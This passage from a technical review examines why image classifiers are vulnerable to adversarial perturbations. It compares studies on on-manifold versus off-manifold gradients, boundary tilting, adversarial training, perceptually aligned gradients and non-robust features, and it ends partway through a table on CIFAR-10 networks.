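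Another problem with the score changes is that Shamir and colleagues computed each perturbation at the photograph but measured its effect after adding it to the reconstruction. The shares of 8%, 4% and 2% therefore describe how the classifier responds near reconstructed images, where its gradient may differ. The attack distances don't have this problem because those attacks start from the photographs.

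A result close to the random baseline is also hard to interpret. If the estimated tangent space were unrelated to the real one, any perturbation computed without reference to the estimate would give about the same ratio as a random vector. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet ratios could therefore mean either that the gradient is unrelated to the manifold or that the tangent space estimate is poor.

The MNIST result is more informative. The ratio was 3.68, while an unrelated tangent space would have given a ratio near 7, so perturbations of these digits have a larger component along the estimated manifold than chance would produce. The conclusion that perturbations are mostly off-manifold would also hold if the estimates had a large error. If the true on-manifold component on CIFAR-10 were twice as long as the estimate, the off-manifold component would still have 93% of the perturbation's length. But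 the ratios on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are too close to the baseline, and too uncertain, to show that training reduces the gradient's component along the manifold.

The images offer some evidence that the estimated directions are meaningful. In one MNIST example, the on-manifold component of a perturbation that turns an 8 into a 2 darkens parts of the loops, as if opening them. In a CIFAR-10 example that changes a plane into a ship, the on-manifold component colours the grass blue like the sea. The off-manifold components are hard to interpret. On ImageNet, even on-manifold attacks change the image too little to be noticeable.

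### Classifiers trained on the reconstructions

Replacing the photographs with their reconstructions avoids the reconstruction gap. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) pass a dataset through an autoencoder and train the classifier on the output, with the original labels. Every image then lies exactly on the decoder's surface. For a version of MNIST with 32 by 32 pixels, they generate new digits from random codes and label them with a second classifier.

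They study attribution maps, which assign each pixel a number meant to indicate how much it contributed to the classifier's decision. They measure the share of a map's length that lies in the tangent space, which is the inverse of the ratio used by Shamir and colleagues. The simplest map is the gradient of the predicted label's score. It is closely related to the loss gradient, which is a weighted sum of such gradients over all the labels.

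| Measurement | Tangent directions | On-manifold share of length | Share for a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST perturbations (Shamir and colleagues) | 16 | 27% | 14% |
| Generated digits (Bordt and colleagues) | 10 | 31% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 perturbations (Shamir and colleagues) | 128 | 18% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 reconstructions (Bordt and colleagues) | 144 | 27% | 22% |

The gradient was closer to the tangent space than a random vector was on all six datasets, which include chest X-rays and photographs of the retina, but it still pointed mostly off the manifold. The average gradient for the generated digits had 31% of its length in the tangent space, which puts it at an angle of 72 degrees to that space.

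The two teams disagree about whether CIFAR-10 falls above or below the random baseline, possibly because they trained their classifiers on different images. A classifier trained on photographs can learn to rely on fine detail that the autoencoder removes. The resulting part of its gradient would lie outside the autoencoder's tangent space and so count as off-manifold. A classifier trained on reconstructions never sees that detail, so it cannot learn to rely on it. Bordt and colleagues have a cleaner measurement, but on a simplified version of the problem.

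Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, study attacks that try to recover the faces a classifier was trained on. The attacks adjust an image generator's latent code until the classifier, which was trained on real photographs, recognises a particular person. They measured the loss gradient at the generated faces, whose tangent directions they could compute, so their method has no reconstruction gap. The gradient's on-manifold share was only slightly higher than a random vector's, for both a low-resolution and a high-resolution generator. It stayed low throughout the attack, even as the classifier became more confident about the person's identity.

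The generator was trained on different people from the classifier, so its surface only approximates the manifold of the classifier's training images. As in the work of Shamir and colleagues, a poor approximation would move the result closer to the random baseline. Even so, all these measurements are above or close to the baseline, which is evidence against the prediction that training makes gradients unusually perpendicular to the manifold.

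Bordt and colleagues also measured the gradient's on-manifold share during training on the generated digits. Before training, the share was no better than random. It rose quickly in the first steps, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. After training, it averaged 31%, still well above the baseline.

The early rise in this curve would be expected if training mainly changed the tangent part of the weights, as in the frozen-weights theory of Melamed and colleagues. The later fall resembles boundary tilting or dimpling, in which the network fits difficult images by using directions off the manifold. The frozen-weights theory matches only approximately, because Bordt and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales the update of each weight separately and can therefore change weights in the normal directions that ordinary gradient descent would leave unchanged.

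The gradient also became more aligned with the manifold when the labels were random. It can therefore reflect some of the structure of the images even when the network has learned nothing about what they show. Conversely, Bordt and colleagues prove that accurate classification does not guarantee alignment. They construct a problem that a network solves without error, although its gradient is perpendicular to the tangent space for nearly half the images and lies in it for nearly all the rest.

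To test how well the measure matches what people see, Bordt and colleagues asked participants to compare pairs of attribution maps. On the digits, participants chose the tangent part of a map as more structured than the normal part in 580 of 600 comparisons, and never chose the normal part. When they compared two complete maps of the same digit, they preferred the one with the larger tangent share 315 times and the other 143 times. The average tangent shares of the two maps were 38% and 32%.

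Participants judged which map better highlighted the object in CIFAR-10 images. They chose the plain gradient 36 times and Input × Gradient, which multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, 217 times. The average tangent share was 27% for the gradient and 43% for Input × Gradient. Multiplying by the pixel values also copies some of the image into the map, which could make the object easier to see regardless of what the classifier uses.

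Even a random vector looks structured if it lies in the tangent space, as Bordt and colleagues point out, so visible structure in the tangent part does not prove that the classifier relies on it. The same caution applies to the on-manifold components that Shamir and colleagues show. A blue patch that suggests the sea is better evidence than structure alone because it matches the target label, but it comes from a few selected examples.

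### When on-manifold attacks appear stronger

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) report in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones, the opposite of what Shamir and colleagues concluded. Their two definitions of "on-manifold" both differ from the one used in the earlier measurements.

Their first attack changes the code of an image generator instead of the pixels. On networks with standard training, the accuracy under each attack was:

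| Dataset | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| ImageNet | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |

The latent attack was stronger only on CIFAR-10, by two percentage points. The limits on the two attacks are also not comparable. The pixel attack could change each CIFAR-10 value by at most 8/255, while the latent attack could change the code by up to 0.1, a limit that Xiao and colleagues chose by looking at the quality of the generated images. They note that the resulting pixel changes can be large. The latent attack therefore tests whether a network makes errors on generated images some distance away, not whether tangent directions are more effective than normal ones over the same distance.

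Success also depends on the generator and the budget. Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples much harder to obtain than ordinary ones, both with their image generators and with their synthetic letters.

The second attack by Xiao and colleagues is a fairer comparison because both versions have the same L2 budget in pixel space. For each class, they compute the principal components of the training images and treat the highest-variance directions as on-manifold and the lowest-variance ones as off-manifold. On a CIFAR-10 network with 92.14% clean accuracy, restricting the attack to the top 500 directions reduced accuracy to 12%, and restricting it to the bottom 500 reduced accuracy to 22%. An attack using all 3,072 directions reduced it to 5.27%.

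This comparison gives each attack the same number of directions. Shamir and colleagues gave their off-manifold attack 2,944 directions and their on-manifold attack only 128. If the gradient were random, the two attacks by Xiao and colleagues would be equally strong, but the off-manifold attack by Shamir and colleagues would have a slope almost five times as steep as that of their on-manifold attack. Xiao and colleagues measured the network's sensitivity per direction, whereas Shamir and colleagues measured the combined effect of all the directions of each kind. Normal directions can therefore have a greater combined effect even if each one matters less.

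High-variance directions need not be tangent to the manifold either. If the CIFAR-10 manifold has 26 dimensions, at most 26 of the top 500 directions can be tangent to it at any particular image, and at least 474 lead off it. For example, a faint, smooth wave across a photograph of a frog could lie entirely within the span of the top 500 directions and still be a change that no camera would record. The attack that Xiao and colleagues call on-manifold may thus be mostly off-manifold as the other measurements define it.

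Their result shows that this network is more sensitive to directions in which the images vary a lot than to those in which they hardly vary. This is consistent with Bordt and colleagues' finding that gradients are closer to the tangent space than they would be by chance. It fits less well with boundary tilting, in which the gradient turns towards directions of low variance, but that theory requires some variance, and the bottom 500 directions may have too little.

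It is also awkward for the theoretical analysis by Xiao and colleagues. They assume Gaussian data and use a loss that measures how improbable an image is. In a direction with variance λ, the derivative of this loss is z/λ, where z is the image's distance from the mean in that direction. A typical z is √λ, so a typical derivative is

√λ / λ = 1/√λ

Reducing the variance by a factor of 100 therefore makes the derivative ten times larger. Xiao and colleagues conclude that ordinary attacks concentrate on off-manifold directions and neglect on-manifold ones, which agrees with the usual view. But in their CIFAR-10 experiment, the directions of lowest variance were less effective. This is probably because the theoretical loss rises whenever an image becomes improbable, whereas a classifier's loss depends only on its scores for the labels, which may barely change even when the change to the image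 is highly improbable.

### The frequencies of a perturbation

Natural images have more power at low frequencies than at high ones, so a perturbation without this bias is unlikely to be a natural change. The power spectrum can therefore provide evidence about naturalness without an autoencoder.

*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) compares 200 CIFAR-10 images before and after several kinds of attack. All the attacks changed mainly the middle and high frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) likewise finds that perturbations computed for a standard network have a larger share of high frequencies than natural images do. But it describes their power as spread evenly over all frequencies, including low ones, as in static.

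*A Fourier Perspective* finds that removing high frequencies from images does not make a network robust. Blurring would remove a perturbation that consisted only of high frequencies, but if a perturbation's power is spread evenly across frequencies, a filter that keeps only the lower half of the frequencies in each direction still leaves a quarter of that power. An attacker who knows about the filter can also put the entire perturbation into the frequencies it keeps.

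Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) conclude in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset, with marked differences between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on images from ImageNet. They call it a misconception that adversarial examples are high-frequency noise. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) supports this with a filtering test. The high-frequency part of a perturbation reduced accuracy more than an equally wide band of low frequencies on CIFAR-10, but less on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

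The CIFAR-10 result seems to conflict with the one by Xiao and colleagues, since the principal components with the highest variance are mostly low-frequency waves, but the experiments impose the restriction at different stages. Filtering a finished perturbation shows which of its parts have the most effect. Restricting the attack from the start lets it find the best perturbation within the allowed directions, which may look nothing like the filtered one. A network can thus be vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations even if an unrestricted attack makes little use of them.

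A perturbation can consist of low frequencies and still be unnatural. In Corbino's test, adding a smooth, regular wave to a photograph of peppers hardly changed the spectral measure, but the result was not a natural photograph. A normal spectrum therefore does not show whether a change is off-manifold, although an unusual one is evidence that it is.

Corbino uses the spectral difference to build a detector. It converts the image to greyscale and computes

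T = gradient energy / squared pixel norm

Here "gradient" means changes in brightness across the image, not the gradient of the loss. The gradient energy is a weighted sum of the squared differences between nearby pixels, and the squared pixel norm is the sum of the squared pixel values. Noise raises the gradient energy much more than the squared pixel norm, so it raises their ratio, T. The detector reports an attack when T exceeds a threshold, which the user sets so that only a chosen fraction of clean images exceed it. The detector does not need access to the classifier or examples of attacks.

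With the simplest difference formula, T for the photograph of peppers was 0.023 before the attack, 0.094 after one sign step and 0.045 after projected gradient descent. A more accurate formula, which uses more neighbouring pixels, separated the attacked images from the clean one somewhat better.

The threshold is the weak point, because we cannot tell from one photograph how much T varies between clean images. Koch and colleagues' spectra suggest that it varies a great deal. If their average slopes of −2.03 for natural scenes and −3.54 for faces held at all frequencies, T would be roughly 50 times as large for a scene as for a face of the same size, brightness and contrast. An attack that doubles T would be hard to detect in a mixed collection of photographs, since a perturbed face could easily have a lower T than a clean landscape.

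Corbino's budget of 16/255 also makes detection easier than usual. A perturbation's energy grows with the square of its amplitude, so at 4/255 it would add a sixteenth as much. If the noise kept the same pattern, one sign step would then raise T by about 19%, and projected gradient descent by about 6%. Corbino acknowledges that an attacker who knows about the detector could bring T close to its clean value by accepting fewer successful attacks or using a larger budget.

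## Experiments that retrain the classifier

Measurements on a trained network show where its gradient points, but not why. If training determines how steeply the output changes in directions perpendicular to the manifold, then changing the training images or the training method should change both the gradient's direction and the size of the perturbation needed to fool the network.

### Noise perpendicular to the data

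Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, blame adversarial examples on small-scale features such as fine texture. These features vary little between images but correlate well with the label, so networks learn to rely on them. To measure this reliance, Li and colleagues compute the principal components v₁, v₂, … of the training images, in order of decreasing variance. They then compute the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the first d components:

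α_d = [(g · v₁)² + … + (g · v_d)²] / ‖g‖²

On CIFAR-10, the first 300 components hold 97% of the images' variance. They hold only 4.0% of the squared gradient of a standard DenseNet and 5.6% of that of a Wide-ResNet, two common network designs, compared with 9.8% for a random vector. The first 800 components hold 27% and 35% of the squared gradient, compared with 26% for a random vector. Relative to a random vector, the gradient is thus smaller along the directions in which the images vary most and larger along the next few hundred, as boundary tilting predicts.

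In four standard ImageNet networks, however, the first 400 components hold 1.1% to 2.1% of the squared gradient, more than the roughly 0.3% expected for a random vector at the usual image size.

Li and colleagues also tracked the share during training on CIFAR-10. It was low before training, peaked after the first pass through the data, and then fell. Bordt and colleagues found the same rise and fall on generated digits, using a different estimate of the manifold.

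To stop a network from using small-scale features, Li and colleagues change the training images as follows:

1. Keep the first d principal components of each image and set all the others to zero.
2. Add random noise to the next ten components, ten times as strong as the images' own variation in them.
3. Train the network in the ordinary way on the modified images with their original labels.

The noise is unrelated to the label, so a network that responds to those ten directions makes more errors on its training images. The test images are unmodified. The table gives the DenseNet's results, including the average L2 length of the smallest perturbation that a strong attack found.

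| Training | Error on clean images | Average perturbation | Squared gradient in first 300 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.9% | 0.090 | 4% |
| First 800 components | 7.0% | 0.160 | 24% |
| First 800 components, plus noise | 8.8% | 0.208 | 46% |
| First 300 components | 11.7% | 0.256 | 71% |
| First 300 components, plus noise | 16.5% | 0.308 | 94% |
| TRADES (a form of adversarial training) | 21.2% | 0.664 | 42% |

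With noise, the attack needed perturbations 2.3 to 3.4 times as large as for the standard network. For the Wide-ResNet, the factors were 2.2 and 2.8. The linear rule for the distance to the boundary predicts increases of roughly this size. Removing the part of the gradient outside the first d components, without changing the rest, would multiply the distance by about 1/√α_d. For the standard DenseNet, this factor is 1.9 when d is 800 and 5.0 when d is 300.

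The method blocks only those directions normal to the manifold in which images vary least. The attacker can still use the remaining components, and most of these also lead off the manifold, like the high-variance directions that Xiao and colleagues tested.

Li and colleagues argue that the gradient's direction matters more than its size. On the DenseNet, adding noise to the 800-component images made the average gradient slightly longer, yet the attack needed a larger perturbation. But in the same comparison on the Wide-ResNet, the gradient became shorter, and a longer gradient doesn't bring the boundary closer if the margin grows too. Training with TRADES gives stronger evidence against their view. It put less of the gradient in the first 300 components than the strongest noise training did, but it shortened the gradient so much that the attack needed a perturbation more than twice as large.

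They also combined the 300-component images, without noise, with a different loss function. At a budget of 8/255, the network's accuracy was 43.9% after ten attack steps and 29.2% after fifty. An adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only from 50.5% to 48.9%. Some of the first network's apparent robustness therefore came from stopping the attack too early.

### Adversarial training makes gradients recognisable

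Adversarial training changes where the gradient points, even though it makes no reference to the manifold and trains the network to resist perturbations in every direction within the budget. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) credits Tsipras and colleagues (2018) with first noticing that the gradients of robust networks look much more meaningful to people than those of standard networks. Shamir and colleagues cite the same 2018 work for the finding that adversarial images made against robust networks partly resemble the class the network mistakes them for. Researchers later named the effect perceptually aligned gradients and also found it in networks that average their output over many noisy copies of an image, so it does not depend on adversarial training alone.

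Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, tested whether such gradients look meaningful because they lie closer to the manifold. They trained an image generator with an encoder on each of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They approximated the manifold by the set of images the generator could produce, and estimated an image's distance to it by the L2 distance between the image and its reconstruction.

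On all three datasets, adversarial examples made against robust networks were closer to the surface than those made against standard networks. Training with a larger budget brought them closer still. Searching for the nearest image on the surface, instead of using the encoder, gave the same results.

This method needs no tangent directions, but Kim and colleagues left out attacks that failed to change the label. Such failures are more common against robust networks, so the comparison may cover different images for different networks. The principal components provide a separate check. In two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues found about 15% of the squared gradient in the first 400 components, at least seven times the share in the standard networks.

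Kim and colleagues suggest that adversarial training undoes boundary tilting. They trained small networks to separate two Gaussian clouds of points in a plane. The standard network's boundary tilted along the direction in which the points varied least, so perturbed points left the clouds. Training against a weak attack reduced the tilt, and training against a strong attack reduced it further, so that perturbations moved points of one class towards the other.

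Shamir and colleagues offer another explanation, based on their dimpled manifold model. The perturbed training images lie off the manifold but keep their original labels, so the boundary needs deeper dimples to go round them. Once the dimples are deep enough, the shortest way across the boundary runs partly along the manifold, and the gradient has a larger on-manifold component. Both explanations predict the direction of the change that Kim and colleagues measured, so the measurement does not favour either.

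A gradient that looks like an object might still not show which pixels the network uses. To test this, Kim and colleagues blanked out the CIFAR-10 pixels that the gradient ranked as most important, trained new networks on the altered images, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from blanking out random pixels. The larger the perturbations allowed in adversarial training, the better the gradient was at finding pixels that mattered. The reverse test, which keeps only the top-ranked pixels, gave mostly the same result, except for the plain gradient of networks trained against L2 perturbations. The networks with the most informative gradients were also the least accurate on clean images.

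### Why robustness and alignment go together

Srinivas and colleagues connect the gradient's direction to something easier to measure, the network's response to random noise. Let f be the output for one label and u a random noise pattern whose pixel values are independent and have standard deviation σ. Let u_off be the part of u normal to the manifold. Off-manifold robustness is then the ratio

ρ = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

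where E is the average over noise patterns. A small ρ means that the normal part of the noise causes little of the total change in the output. Their theorem states that, as σ approaches zero, ρ equals the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold:

ρ = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

The proof is short:

1. For very small noise, the output changes by g · u.
2. The noise values are independent, so the average of (g · u)² is σ²‖g‖².
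3. The normal part of the noise changes the output by g · u_off, which depends only on g_off. The average of its square is σ²‖g_off‖².
4. Dividing the second average by the first cancels σ².

If ρ is 0.1, for example, the on-manifold component's length is √0.9, or about 95%, of the gradient's. A network that is much more robust off the manifold than on it must therefore have a gradient that lies approximately on the manifold. The theorem is an equivalence, so it does not explain why adversarial training would make a network robust in this way.

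For that, Srinivas and colleagues look at a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which splits into two parts:

λ‖g‖² = λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖²

Shrinking g_on makes classification worse because the network needs some slope along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but shrinking g_off doesn't make it worse if all the images lie exactly on the manifold. A penalty that applies equally in every direction should therefore remove g_off first. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that adversarial training with a small budget acts like a penalty on the gradient's length, so it should have the same effect. Srinivas and colleagues offer this argument as an intuition and acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof.

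The experiment used many networks of one design, trained on CIFAR-10 with different methods and to different degrees of robustness. An autoencoder with a code of 128 numbers supplied the directions tangent to the manifold. The experiment measured how much each network's output changed when random noise of a fixed length was added along the manifold or perpendicular to it. Networks with little or no robustness training were more sensitive to perpendicular noise than to noise along the manifold. As robustness training grew stronger, sensitivity to perpendicular noise fell steadily, while sensitivity along the manifold hardly changed at first. With still stronger training, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

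This measurement is a weaker test than ρ because the two kinds of noise had the same length, whereas ordinary noise has far more of its length in the 2,944 normal directions than in the 128 tangent ones. If the output responds equally to on-manifold and off-manifold noise of the same length, the theorem gives a ρ of 0.96, the same as for a random gradient. To bring ρ down to 0.5, on-manifold noise would have to change the output 4.8 times as much as off-manifold noise of the same length. A network's gradient therefore becomes better aligned with the manifold than a random vector when the network becomes less sensitive off the manifold than on it, but the gradient may still be far from lying on the manifold.

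By the same calculation, if standard networks respond more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise of equal length, their gradients are more perpendicular to the estimated manifold than random vectors are. The principal components and the autoencoder measurement by Shamir and colleagues give the same result for CIFAR-10 photographs. The evidence that training turns gradients away from the manifold is therefore stronger for CIFAR-10 than for any other dataset, though all three estimates of the manifold are crude.

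Srinivas and colleagues measured how recognisable a classifier's gradient is by comparing it with the direction in which an image becomes more probable. They estimated this direction with the denoiser of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. They scored the similarity with LPIPS, a learned measure that compares two pictures by another network's responses to them.

Similarity was highest at intermediate levels of robustness. Weakly robust networks were accurate but sensitive off the manifold, and their gradients looked like noise. Excessively robust networks lost sensitivity along the manifold as well as off it, and both their accuracy and the similarity fell. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. No people judged these pictures, so the result depends on how well LPIPS and the diffusion model approximate human perception.

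Srinivas and colleagues add that a recognisable gradient should highlight only the parts of the image that determine the label. They show that the gradient of an ideal classifier, one that knows the exact probability of every image in every class, is a difference between class gradients:

∇log p(y | x) = ∇log p(x | y) − Σ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j)

The sum is over all classes j. If the background is unrelated to the class, it contributes equally to every term and cancels. The proof assumes that each class gradient is tangent to the same data manifold, which may not hold if different classes lie on separate manifolds.

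One experiment placed the letter A, which was unrelated to the label, above or below each MNIST digit. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. In datasets with many varied classes, the background often does help identify the class, so even an ideal classifier's gradient may cover the whole image without highlighting any particular part.

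### Training on the wrong labels

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that perturbations change real features of the data that help a network classify new images but that people cannot see. This challenges the impression so far that good training would remove the off-manifold component without losing anything useful.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

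E[y · f(x)] > 0

A feature is robustly useful if its correlation with the correct label stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within the budget for each image. A non-robust feature is useful on clean images but not under attack. Ordinary training reinforces any useful feature, so it does not favor the robust ones.

Their main experiment tests whether perturbations contain such features:

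1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. Choose a wrong target label for each training image. In one version the target is random, so it is occasionally the right label by chance. In the other it is the next label on the list, so every cat becomes a deer.
3. Perturb the image so that the standard network gives it the target label. The L2 budget is 0.5 for CIFAR-10, or about two brightness levels per pixel value.
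4. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed images, with the target labels as if they were correct.
5. Test the new network on clean images with their true labels.

To a person, the training set in the second version looks like thousands of cats labelled "deer". The table shows accuracy on clean test images. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs, birds and fish. The perturbation budget for this dataset was 3.

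| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Part of the random version's success could come from faint visible features that the attack adds along with the invisible ones. Gabriel Goh found that this leakage can account for a small amount of accuracy. The next-label version rules out this explanation because its visible content is paired with the wrong label, so a network that learned from that content would label a clean cat as a deer. The new network gave clean images the next label only 16.2% of the time and the true label 43.7% of the time.

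A control experiment used a robust network to make the perturbations. Perturbations within the size limit could not change that network's predictions, so they should contain little information about the target class. A network trained on these images, each labeled with the next class, gave the true label to 5.8% of clean images and the next label to 65.5%, which shows that it had learned from the visible content.

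In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. For each original image, they picked another image at random and changed it until it produced the same response in a robust network's last hidden layer as the original did. They gave the changed image the original's label and trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. The new network classified 85.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 48.2% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25. A network trained on the original images scored 4.5% under the same attack. When they used a standard network instead of the robust one to make the training images, the new network scored 87.7% on clean images but 0.8% under attack. Changing the training images can therefore improve robustness without changing the training method, although in this case making those images required a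 robust network.

### What the explanations can account for

Shamir and colleagues reply that the geometry of the dimpled manifold can produce the wrong-label result without any non-robust features. Their example uses images of cats and guacamole. Suppose these images lie on a level sheet, and the first network's boundary passes ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε, where its new label is "guacamole", and each guacamole up by 2ε, where its new label is "cat".

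The second network trains only on these displaced images. According to this argument, its boundary first moves close to the displaced images, then bends ε away from each one to put it on the correct side. The boundary ends up at −2ε + ε = −ε near the original cat images and at 2ε − ε = ε near the original guacamole images. The second boundary is therefore almost the same as the first and classifies clean images correctly.

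The reply depends on the second network's dimples being about as shallow as the first network's. Training on the displaced cats only forces the boundary to pass somewhere above −2ε. If it passed above the sheet instead of at −ε, the network would label every clean cat "guacamole". The argument is qualitative, so it does not predict whether the accuracy should be 20% or 90%. Shamir and colleagues say their account does not necessarily contradict the one based on features.

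The wrong-label result is harder to explain with frozen weights. In the theorems of Melamed and colleagues, the effective off-manifold direction comes from one network's random initial weights, and clean images have no component in it. A second network could learn that this direction predicts the target label, but that would not help it classify clean images. For those, it would have to rely on the visible content, which is misleading in the next-label version. Frozen weights may contribute to the sensitivity of real networks, but they do not explain why training on perturbations made for one network lets another recognise clean images.

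Tanay and Griffin attribute boundary tilting to overfitting, but a network cannot learn to classify new images from another network's overfitting. Boundary tilting fits the experiments better if the tilt comes from real information, as it does in a problem that Ilyas and colleagues analyse. In that problem, two classes have Gaussian distributions with the same variances and opposite averages, and the best linear classifier weights each direction by the average divided by the variance in that direction.

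Suppose two classes have averages of ±1 in a direction with variance 1, and ±0.1 in a direction with variance 0.01. Both directions are equally informative, because each average is one standard deviation from zero. The classifier's weights are 1 and 10, so the gradient points almost entirely along the low-variance direction, at 84 degrees to the high-variance one. Moving a class average by 0.2 along the gradient takes it to the decision boundary.

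Ilyas and colleagues prove that robust training acts as if each variance s were larger than it is:

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

Here λ falls as the budget grows, and the result holds for small budgets in a slightly simplified version of the problem. With λ = 10, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The gradient turns to 41 degrees, and the distance from a class average to the boundary grows from 0.20 to 0.82. But the error on clean data rises from 8% to 14%, because the classifier relies less on an informative direction. Ilyas and colleagues note that in more than two dimensions, robust training does not always turn the gradient towards the line between the class averages, as it did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. They prove only that it improves the worst-case alignment.

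The example also shows that a perturbation can be off-manifold by one measure and still carry information about the class. A flat approximation to the data would keep the direction with variance 1 and treat the other direction as perpendicular to the manifold, even though the classes differ along it. An autoencoder that discards fine texture can likewise treat a change in texture as off-manifold even when texture helps distinguish the classes. The results of Ilyas and colleagues therefore count against the claim that the off-manifold component contains no information. That component can still lead away from natural images, because a perturbation can shift a texture much further than in any photograph, and in a pattern no photograph has.

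### The directions a network classifies by

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, reached a similar conclusion without training on wrong labels. For each class, they moved images to the decision boundary and found the directions in which the boundary curved most on average. Each direction is a pattern of pixel changes, and adding it to almost any image raised or lowered the score for that class. One such pattern, a faint diamond striping, changed the classification of a deer image to frog.

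They then kept only the images' components in a chosen set of directions. Keeping a fairly small number of strongly curved directions often preserved most of the network's accuracy on both training and test images, while keeping a similar number of the flattest directions preserved little. Adversarial perturbations from several attacks also lay largely in the strongly curved directions, so the network was most vulnerable in the directions it used to classify.

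Jetley and colleagues also confined an attack to different sets of directions. The attack needed only small perturbations when the set captured enough of the images for a person to recognise the objects, and large ones when it did not. This conflicts with a purely off-manifold account, in which the directions that hold little of the images should be the most dangerous. They derived these sets from adversarial perturbations, so attacks should be expected to succeed in the leading directions. The link between these directions and accuracy on clean images is more informative, because the method does not require directions that fool a network to be useful for classification.

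If a classifier relies on the same directions that make it vulnerable, discarding some of them should reduce both its accuracy and its vulnerability. Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet pictures from 227 to 100 pixels per side and enlarged them again before classification. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.1%. The resizing looked like a defence, but it mostly weakened perturbations that had been computed without it. These changed the label of only 42% of the images at their original strength, but 88% at ten times that strength, when their norm was still only about 1.5% of the pictures' norm.

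The results of Li and colleagues also fit this account, since every step that made the DenseNet harder to fool raised its error on clean images. Srinivas and colleagues found less conflict at first, as off-manifold sensitivity fell before accuracy dropped steeply. A network may therefore have some off-manifold sensitivity that can be removed with little loss of accuracy and some that its accuracy depends on.

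Not every perturbation has to use features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and found that a new network trained on them could not learn to classify clean images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such perturbations exist alongside the ones they studied. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them adversarial bugs and argues that the theory of non-robust features leaves them out. It illustrates the distinction with a decision boundary that allows both kinds of perturbation.

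Transfer between networks may help to tell the two kinds of perturbation apart. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-label images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first network's perturbations when given ordinary training instead. We would expect this if transferable perturbations use features that many networks learn, while bugs exploit the peculiarities of a single network.

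## Large perturbations and what people see in them

An attacker with no limit on the size of the perturbation can keep following the gradient until the network is nearly certain of the attacker's chosen class. The network and people agree if people also see that class in the final image, and disagree if people see static instead.

### Climbing the gradient from noise

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli ran this search in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, on 18 CIFAR-10 networks that range from a standard one to some of the most robust. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images that the network assigns to c with high confidence:

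{x : p(c | x) > 0.9}

Here p(c | x) is the probability the network assigns to class c for image x. They collect images from this set with a variant of projected gradient descent that puts no limit on the size of the perturbation. It starts from random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and follows the gradient of log p(c | x) to raise the probability of the class until it passes 0.9.

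To measure how many dimensions these images occupy, they find the variance λ along each principal component of the collection and compute the participation ratio:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is k. Directions with little variance add little to the ratio, so variances of 1, 1 and 0.01 give 2.02.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network and still about 250 for the most robust networks, compared with about 10 for photographs of a single class. On ImageNet, it exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard network, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class of a standard network fills nearly all of pixel space, so every image lies close to every class. They think this is why adversarial examples exist, and that nobody will remove them without first shrinking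 the networks' classes to roughly the size of human ones.

Most of the collected images look like noise. Recognisable ones appeared only in the classes with the lowest ratios, and only in the more robust networks. The table shows four of the 18 networks and their accuracy under attack at 8/255.

| Accuracy under attack | Participation ratio | Recognisable images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 | None |
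| 43.2% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | None |
| 60.0% | 289 and 307 for the two recognisable classes | Dog, horse |
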